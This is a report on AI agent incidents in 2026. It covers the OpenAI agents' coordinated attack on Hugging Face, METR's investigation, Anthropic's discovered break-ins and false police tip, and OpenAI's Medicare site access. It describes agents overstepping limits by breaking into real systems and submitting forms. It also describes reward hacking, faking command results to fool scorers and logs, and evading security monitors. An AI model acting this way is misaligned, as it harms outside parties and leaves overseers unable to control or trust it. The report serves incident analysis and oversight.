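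The rebuild removed the message board and corrected one weakness, but within two days the agents found another weakness and created a new board. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, and later found in a review that reward hacking and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training. Correcting the agent's permission was a lasting fix in the invented case of the water company because that agent was assumed to use the permissions it had and not search for others, whereas OpenAI's agents had learned to look for weaknesses.

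OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had classed the alert of 27 June as severe, this rule would have stopped the evaluation two weeks before the attack.

The company is also extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which did not cover the evaluations in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, claims that the current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved its monitoring for the review using what it had learned about this incident, so a good result on the same incident is unsurprising and is limited evidence that the monitors would catch the next failure, which may look different.

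### Two investigations with different access

Ryan Greenblatt, a staff member at Redwood Research, joined two METR employees as a contractor, and the three wrote one report. Redwood, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, did not run a separate investigation.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | OpenAI | OpenAI invited them; METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models |
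| Time | 37 days from attribution to publication | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August, plus writing |
| Records | Its own systems, evaluations and training runs | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
| People | Staff from across the company, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike | Nine OpenAI researchers, interviewed in some depth |
| Scope | Events from April to late July, their causes and planned changes | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July |
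| Control of the text | OpenAI | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The transcripts were valuable because they included each agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Hugging Face had only the traces left on its own systems, so it could reconstruct what the agents did but had to guess why.

METR could not run the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. Unlike the withdrawn models discussed earlier, the failed version still existed, and restricting access to it was a reasonable precaution. But without access, METR could not test whether the agents would still attack if one condition changed, such as the number of impossible tasks.

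OpenAI also took time to find every copy of the model. It reported that the whole model family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July, nine days after it had linked the attack to its agents.

### How many agents took part, and how they worked together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July, each meant to work alone. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

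Some agents acted as managers. One of them sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents developed conventions for claiming a task, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on their task, because the results would help the others. METR concludes that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time.

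The agents often cooperated clumsily. OpenAI describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. It also quotes one that hesitated to attack Hugging Face without authorisation, then went ahead when another agent, which had no more authority than it did, posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

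METR also searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. This matters for incident reporting because a developer might hope that at least one agent in a thousand would warn someone.

### Why the agents attacked

In an early account, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that a later correction replaced a strong claim about answer keys with a more cautious one. OpenAI's technical report also says that the agents' goal was to cheat by finding solutions online.

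METR instead concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret text. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not allow this. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. But they had read the paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text.

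OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the text they already had and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's summary agrees with METR on this, although its technical report puts more emphasis on stolen solutions.

OpenAI's data support the idea that impossible tasks mattered. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The ratio between the two groups is

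$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The comparison does not prove that impossibility caused the attack, since agents also spend longer on hard tasks and therefore have more time to find the board. In either case, hiding the answer keys better would not have been enough. OpenAI says it is now training models to recognise a broken task and stop, which addresses METR's explanation more directly.

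The two reports describe the agents' attempts to hide their cheating differently. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. METR found false command results in at least 96 of the transcripts it received, or about 7%. Both statements could be true if the agents received false results and the logs recorded those results accurately, but anyone who relied on the logs would still have been misled. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

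### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI held all the evidence that METR saw, and much more, so in principle it could have made every one of METR's findings itself. But it could not provide an outsider's assurance that it had selected the evidence fairly, and METR's three visits show why that assurance was worth having.

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR later tested whether the selection was complete by taking random messages from the board and trying to find the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

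OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, some of which METR already had. METR sampled 100 messages at random and found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for another six. With one message unmatched, up to 4.7% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. The new set was still a great improvement, and it changed the findings. METR learned only on this third visit that agents had faked command results.

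OpenAI's staff searched for the behaviour they already knew about, and so they missed other behaviour. Internal investigators can easily make this mistake, and readers of their report would have no way of noticing it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates and could remove text, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgements about drafting and redactions. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board do not have this worry, because an airline cannot refuse them.

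The investigators also had far too much text to read in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents lied but was not confident it would have noticed. It had little alternative to using them, and other investigators of large agent incidents will probably face the same problem.

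METR's investigation did not cover the earlier warnings, OpenAI's response, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the planned changes would work. The public has only OpenAI's account of these matters. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted on the day of publication that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

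Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The cause was within METR's scope, but METR only suspects that some external process ended them and does not know which. The attack lost most of its force before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, so nobody knows how far it would have gone if the others had kept running.

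METR has since asked for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This access would let them test explanations of the cause, which they could not do in August.

### Whether the findings could have shaped GPT-6 Astra

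On 25 July, after the breach, OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). AFP reported that the company began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

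The reports came out eight days before Astra launched, which was too little time for another organisation to study them and suggest changes to the model. OpenAI had more time, since it knew of the incident 45 days before the launch and was learning about the causes throughout.

How much Astra could still change depended on its stage of training. A model from the same family, with different later training, was already running evaluations on 19 July. Astra's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had therefore probably finished before OpenAI knew about the breach. The later stages could still be changed. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it was already building many of its advances in alignment into its "next generation of models", but it did not say which of these advances would be in Astra.

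Developers can change the safeguards around a model faster than its weights. OpenAI now requires monitoring of Astra-class models' reasoning whenever they use tools. It also wrote a new test of how often agents compromise the systems around them during ExploitGym, and found that such compromises can be more than 100 times rarer when a model runs with the public product's instructions and software. Even if that reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would still have joined the attack, and the early breakthroughs took only a few agents.

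Dubach notes that OpenAI has said Astra was not involved in the incident. The technical report is consistent with this, but it also describes how, on 19 July, agents running on the model related to Astra found access keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control of an OpenAI service. Two models with different later training had by then misused the same service, so the cause was probably not specific to one of them. This is a good reason to run the new test on every later model, including Astra.

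A fault could also pass from one model to another through training data, as the goblin habit did. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the research model would have contributed to public models in this way. OpenAI's decision to stop work on derived models reduces the risk, but outsiders cannot check whether its list of those models was complete.

### The incident under the state laws

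In July, Arnold and Llerena asked whether the state laws would have required OpenAI to report the attack. Only California's law was in force, and only its deception category could apply, because the attack had caused none of the harms that the other three categories require.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by using stolen information to pass its test. But the agents might simply have used every means available to pass, and nobody outside the company knew then whether they had tried to hide what they had done. METR's later findings make the case for deception much stronger. At least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and some succeeded on a small scale.

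The law also requires that the deception serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and this condition was probably met. METR found that agents often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, which are plainly a form of monitoring. In the cases METR saw, agents that aimed to alter their records were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. A lawyer could argue that fooling the scorer doesn't meet the condition, because a scorer only gives marks and controls nothing.

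**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The attack began during an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met too, because ExploitGym was designed to measure whether agents can exploit a specified flaw, not whether they would deceive their developer or attack a real company. The best counterargument is that OpenAI had removed safeguards to see the most its models could do. But it wanted to see this on the assigned tasks, and the instructions told the models to use only the intended flaw.

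Arnold and Llerena regard materially increased catastrophic risk as the hardest condition to satisfy. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the attack itself was far from a catastrophe under the law. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, so a loose reading of the condition would cover nearly everything.

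The incident probably fell short of the law's threshold, though by less than it seemed to in July. There is a reasonable case that it met the threshold, which depends on what an incident demonstrates. This one demonstrated that hundreds of agents could organise an attack on a company's live systems without human direction. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that current abilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the outside investigators used the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence. But a court would want a link between the attack and deaths or damage on the scale that the law describes, and neither report provides one.

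The test is badly suited to an incident of this kind because evidence about deception can emerge after the reporting deadline. If OpenAI had discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, its report to California would have been due on 4 August. METR learned about the faked command results, the best public evidence on whether the agents had practised deception, on its third visit, which began on 15 August.

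The short statement that California requires could also have left out most of what Arnold and Llerena thought officials would need to know, including what instructions the agents had, which safeguards were off, how OpenAI detected the breach, how quickly it told those affected, and whether there had been earlier signs. The two August reports cover all of these points at least partly. OpenAI chose to tell the public far more than the law could have required, but another developer could choose to release nothing.

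The EU's rules fit the attack somewhat better. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, a signatory that became aware of its model's involvement on 20 July would have had until 25 July to report it. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing might have covered the research model, because it was not on the market. The case for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker because customers were already using it, although the agents in the attack ran a version without the usual safeguards. In either case, the European Commission could not yet enforce these duties when the attack took place.

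## Incidents discovered weeks or months later, July to October 2026

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July 2026 about the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI also reviewed its earlier training and evaluation work. Both companies found incidents that nobody had noticed when they happened. By October the public had learned that Claude models had broken into the systems of four outside parties, sent the police a false tip about a murder and submitted visa applications to the US government. An OpenAI model had entered an Australian government site without permission, and Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Few of these incidents did much known damage, but some went unnoticed for months while the developers launched new models.

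### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on 23 July that covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found signs that day that Claude had done so, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had identified six runs in which a model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. It sent notices to all three on 27 July, but had reached only two when it published its account on 30 July.

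The earliest of these incidents happened in April. In all six runs, the model's task was to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the practice environment. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

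The search took about a day, so the incidents were not hard to find once someone looked. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In a letter to the company, US Representative Casar's office points out that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This seems a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring in the spring. The episode is also a good argument for disclosing incidents early, because one developer's statement led another to find three break-ins within three days.

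Nobody can read 141,006 transcripts in a day. At one minute each, they would take a single reader about 2,350 hours, so software must have done most of the sorting. Random spot checks by staff would not have worked. With six bad runs among 141,006, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains even one of them is about 4%:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.04$$

A targeted search is much more efficient, but it finds only what its designers thought to look for, and only in the records they included.

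### What the first search missed

The first search missed at least one break-in. SecurityWeek reports that it left out a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR, the organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The transcripts included a record of a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a copy saved partway through training). OpenAI's first set of transcripts for METR was also incomplete. Both companies discovered these omissions because they had to give their records to an outside organisation.

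The first search also covered only cybersecurity tests in which the internet connection should have been off. An early sign that this was too narrow came on 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic later extended its search to tests of this kind. The company explains in its October report, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), that it first looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins and found none. It then lowered the severity threshold and found several more cases.

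Transcripts are also limited as evidence because they record what a model wrote and which commands it gave, but not necessarily what those commands did to someone else's computer. The model's written reasoning can mislead a search too. Mythos 5 correctly wrote that publishing its software would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A search for runs in which a model knowingly did harm could easily miss that run. Network logs provide a second source of evidence, and Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

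Anthropic could find the January break-in in August only because it had kept the records of its own tests for at least seven months.

### The false tip and the visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the less serious cases on 9 October. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

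The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that Anthropic was using to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Late on the evening of 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The site's spam filter caught the message, so no homicide investigator saw it.

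Haiku 4.5 had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but the model's intent would have made little difference to an investigator who followed up the tip.

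The visa applications are less well documented. A State Department official confirmed that an Anthropic model under test had submitted one application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. PJ Media dates the 19 applications to 2025, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates them to August 2026, after the one in May. The 2026 date seems more likely.

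Anthropic did not name the agencies. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, attributes the visa applications to a case in which a model could not open the practice copy of a government form and submitted the real one. This is plausible, but Anthropic's report also describes a test in which Haiku 4.5 repeatedly submitted a form when it should have stopped before the last step. The 20 applications could have come from either test.

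If the year was 2026, Claude submitted most of the applications after Anthropic had begun its search and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations. Tests of everyday tasks on live websites apparently continued. Anthropic has since ended the testing process that produced the false tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. It has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

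### OpenAI in Australia, Google and Meta

While reviewing its earlier work, OpenAI found that an experimental internal model had gained unauthorised access to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The model had been asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and it gained access after it had trouble getting the figures. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model looked at source code, internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read any individual patient's records, and Australian officials said that the site is separate from the systems that handle claims.

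The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI identified it in mid-August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the notice went to a general email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, and OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then the company had found unauthorised activity at three more organisations: a crime statistics bureau, a state health department and a national health institute.

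Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the time between the break-ins and Google's confirmation at roughly four months. Both figures can be right if Google learned of the break-ins around July.

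The TechRadar article describes Meta as the fourth developer to disclose unauthorised actions by its agents in training or testing, but gives no dates for Meta's incidents. According to the article, the four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October. The author estimates from his own tally that the true number is probably over 80 and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He does not publish the tally, and his company sells security services, so there is reason for some caution about the larger number.

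### The lags compared

The last column of the table counts public launches between the event and the notice. For the January break-in, it counts launches up to the discovery.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Detection lag | Notification lag | Launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | Unclear | About 7 months | Unclear | At least 6 |
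| Anthropic, three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Up to about 3 months | 3 days | At least 3 |
| Google, three companies | May | Probably around July | Unclear; public in September | About 2 months | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 1 to 4 months | Roughly 10 days | At least 7 since May, 4 since August |
| OpenAI, Medicare site | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | About 58 days | About 26 days | At least 1 |
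| Anthropic, false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days | 4 |

Where both lags are known or can be estimated, the detection lag is longer. It makes up 72 of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case and about 58 of the 84 in the Australian one. By comparison, OpenAI found the connection between its agents and the Hugging Face attack within nine days of the attack's start, with the help of an alert. None of the incidents in the table appears to have set off an alert that anyone acted on.

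Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 before it discovered the April incident in its files. It released Opus 5 on 24 July, the day it identified the three break-ins, so the findings came too late to influence the model's training. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By then it had known about the Medicare site incident for more than two weeks, but the Australian government did not hear of it for another week.

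### An old model that was still at work

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic launched four models during the 81-day lag: Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. This is close to the estimate given at the start, since an average of one launch every 22 days would mean about 3.7 launches in 81 days. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day it discovered the tip, and Haiku 5.5 on the day it told the police.

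None of the four launches replaced the model at fault, Haiku 4.5, which was the newest Haiku until 7 October, almost a year after its release. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, described it as "very much showing its age". Because it had not been replaced, staff could still run the version that failed, which made the investigation easier. The January break-in was harder to investigate in this respect because it involved an unfinished copy of Opus 4.6, and by August Anthropic had launched the finished model and three later Opus models.

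But a model that stays in use also keeps its faults. Anthropic says its training changes will make further misbehaviour less likely, though they can improve only models it has not finished training. Haiku 4.5's weights were already fixed, so only changes to the system around it, such as a ban on submitting forms or a block on live websites, could have protected the Philadelphia police.

Developers would do better to decide which models to monitor by what the models can access than by how capable they are. They watch their most capable models most closely because those could do the most damage, but a less capable model can also send a false tip if it has a web browser, a badly worded instruction and enough runs for something to go wrong. A cheap model is also a natural choice for a task that runs automatically on random pages. Choosing by access would put any model that can act on live systems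 on the list, even if a newer one has made it obsolete.

The July break-ins provide weak evidence that older models may also behave worse. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and carried on. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into this because there were only six runs, in three different exercises. But if the pattern holds, monitoring mainly the newest models would miss many of the runs in which a model is most likely to carry on after recognising a real system.

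### Early notice or a finished inquiry

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They objected to slow detection as well as slow reporting, but debates about how quickly developers should report are mostly about the delay after detection. The question is whether a developer that has found an incident should tell those affected immediately or first find out exactly what happened.

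In Australia, OpenAI chose to complete its internal investigation before giving notice. There are reasonable grounds for waiting. After the notice, the Australian government opened a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, and that effort would have been wasted if the notice had been mistaken. If OpenAI had given notice earlier, it would have had to admit that an AI agent had got into a Medicare site before it could say that no patient records seemed to be involved. A search of a large archive will also turn up many suspicious runs that prove harmless, and reporting each one immediately could flood agencies with false alarms.

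A developer also has a legal reason to wait. Hoefer notes that a candid report, with the date of discovery and the safeguards that fell short, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A nonprofit organisation has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in a case that the company calls completely without merit. This risk is a reason to give candid reports legal protection, but an organisation whose credentials have leaked still needs to be told.

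The argument for early notice is that those affected can do things the developer cannot. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare site, could change the credentials the model had seen and save its own logs. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records.

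Such records may be gone before the notice arrives, because organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days, according to the TechRadar article. The Australian notice came after 84 days and the Philadelphia one after 81, so under a 90-day limit, the logs from the day of the event would have been deleted six and nine days later, respectively. After a four-month delay, they would already be gone. Nobody has published how long these organisations keep their logs.

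OpenAI now accepts much of this argument. Fischer and Presta report that in its apology the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation. It apologized under political pressure, four days after the prime minister made the incident public, so its change of mind may not have been entirely voluntary. Still, the company was best placed to know what waiting had achieved, and it did not claim that the extra weeks were justified.

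The obvious compromise is to report the facts first and the causes later, as in the EU's Code of Practice. For the Medicare site, the first notice would have needed the date, the name of the system, a list of what the model was then known to have opened, a request to change credentials and save logs, and someone to call. OpenAI could presumably have written most of this within days of identifying the activity. The other three organisations and the finding about patient records could have followed in the second report. In Philadelphia, the first notice would have needed only the time and text of the tip, which were both in the transcript.

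Anthropic's handling of the July break-ins comes close to a trial of this approach. It notified the three organisations after three days, published an account after six, and published a longer assessment on 9 September. Apparently the only fact in the first account that has changed is the number of incidents, which rose from three to four, but the explanation has held up less well. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In the September assessment, it called the models' actions misaligned. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely.

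Both sides can cite this case. Early notice worked for describing the events, which Anthropic could read directly from the transcripts. But the early account of the cause was too favourable to the model, which is roughly what the Frontier Model Forum fears from reports made before the analysis is finished. A two-stage report settles most of the dispute if the first stage is limited to events. In July Anthropic also offered a hedged explanation, though no rule required one.

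A first notice has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent its notice to a general inbox, and one of the three organisations that Anthropic tried to notify in July had still not responded when Anthropic published its account. Developers also need a rule for when to send the notice. It would be reasonable to send it once a person has confirmed from the transcript that a model did something it shouldn't have to a system that the developer can identify. Anthropic reached that point in only a day in July. Trivial cases, such as Claude shortening a link with a link-shortening service, could go into a periodic summary.

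The existing deadlines would have made little difference in most of these cases, even if the incidents had met the reporting thresholds and the deadlines had applied to notices to those affected. Only the Australian notice took longer than the 15 days from discovery that California allows. The Philadelphia notice also took longer than the 72 hours allowed by the New York and Illinois laws, but meeting that deadline would have cut the 81-day delay in notifying the police by only six days.

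Regular searches could save far more time than faster notices. If a developer repeated a search like Anthropic's every week, and each search took a day, it would discover most incidents of a known kind within about eight days. Weekly searches would have found the April break-in more than two months sooner. They might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, because in July Anthropic was searching only cybersecurity tests, and nobody had thought to look for a small model filling in forms.

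## Recognising the same failure in successive versions

Weekly searches can catch a failure that someone has already described if it looks much the same the next time, but often it won't. A new version may have different tools, work on a different task and access a different outside system, so its developer has to decide whether a failure comes from the old fault or a new one. To do that, the developer needs a record of what was running each time, a consistent way of describing what went wrong, a test that provokes the fault, and a way of looking for it in everyday use.

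### A record of what was running

A useful record covers the weights, the full instructions, the tools and their permissions, the settings, the hardware and everything the agent read, as well as the model's name and version number. Old instructions added by other software set off Grok's outburst in July 2025, and the hardware caused many of Claude's bad answers that August. The amount of reasoning can matter too. OpenAI found that agents on ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason. It had let some reason for far longer than its public products do.

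NIST's report on its May 2026 workshop stresses detailed records, including those of models, data sources, agents, infrastructure and third-party dependencies, according to ExecutiveGov. The developer, a reseller or a cloud provider may hold many of these records, so workshop participants wanted customers' contracts to include commitments on evidence. A water company whose contract did not mention logs might discover only during an outage that another company holds them.

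With good records, investigators can test why a failure happened. Anthropic restarted Claude Opus 4.7 from points in the saved transcript of one of the model's break-ins and changed one piece of evidence at a time. With nothing changed, the model went on to act against the real company's systems in about 69% of reruns. Added proof that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have gone ahead because it assumed it had permission, not because it thought the target was fake.

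The developer can use this result to choose which condition to vary when testing later versions. A test of the next Opus model should leave it unclear whether the model has permission, and the choice of target hardly matters.

### Sorting incidents by a shared scheme

To compare incidents, investigators at different organisations need to describe them in the same terms, but they don't yet agree on what counts as an incident. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classed the events in its title as a "hazard". Its explanation, written by a language model, was that no direct harm had occurred yet. The events would count as incidents under a definition that includes broken limits.

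The AI Incident Tracker at MIT also relies on language models, which sort the entries of the AI Incident Database because there are too many for people to classify. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with human experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and settled on one answer for each question. The models worked from the same reports and criteria. There were five schemes:

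- the severity of the harm, rated separately for 10 types of harm
- the risk level under the EU AI Act
- the cause, including the stage of the system's life at which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it
- the domain of risk, with seven categories
- the subdomain, with 24 categories

MIT counted exact matches and, for the two schemes with ordered ratings, also calculated quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating of 1 against 4 counts nine times as much as 2 against 3. The two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. On the usual scale, these are "fair" and "moderate".

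On severity, cause and domain, several models agreed with the final human answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On subdomain, the leading models fell short by a margin too small to mean much. The models did badly on EU risk levels, where four of the eight scored below zero, which is worse than chance. Across all the models and prompts tried, 57% of the errors were too low and 43% were too high.

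MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level on every scheme. But MIT tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents it had used to develop them, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would work on new incidents. With only 10 incidents, one changed answer also moves an exact-match score by 10 percentage points. MIT plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker as it changes.

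The model used to classify incidents can also change. When classifying the same incident repeatedly, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, but Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. If MIT changed the model and used the new one only for new incidents, a shift in the trend might come from the classifier rather than from the incidents. MIT intends to reclassify the whole database, which avoids this problem.

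These schemes are probably too coarse for recognising a repeated failure, even when the labels are right. None of the five covers the version that failed, and two incidents can share a subdomain but have nothing else in common. The developers' own labels are closer to what an investigator needs. OpenAI identified four patterns in the Hugging Face attack: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over goals from one another. Anthropic identified two in its break-ins: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. OpenAI's "persistence" and Anthropic's "recklessness" clearly overlap, but nobody can count the cases together until the two companies agree on a definition.

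### Turning an incident into a test

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added three simulated scenarios to its standard pre-release tests and ran all three on eight of its models. In the first, a cybersecurity exercise has no solution within its stated scope. In the second, the model cannot finish a software task without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. The third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in the first scenario, and the share in which it tried to cross the boundary in the second.

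| Model, in order of release | Severely harmful action | Attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

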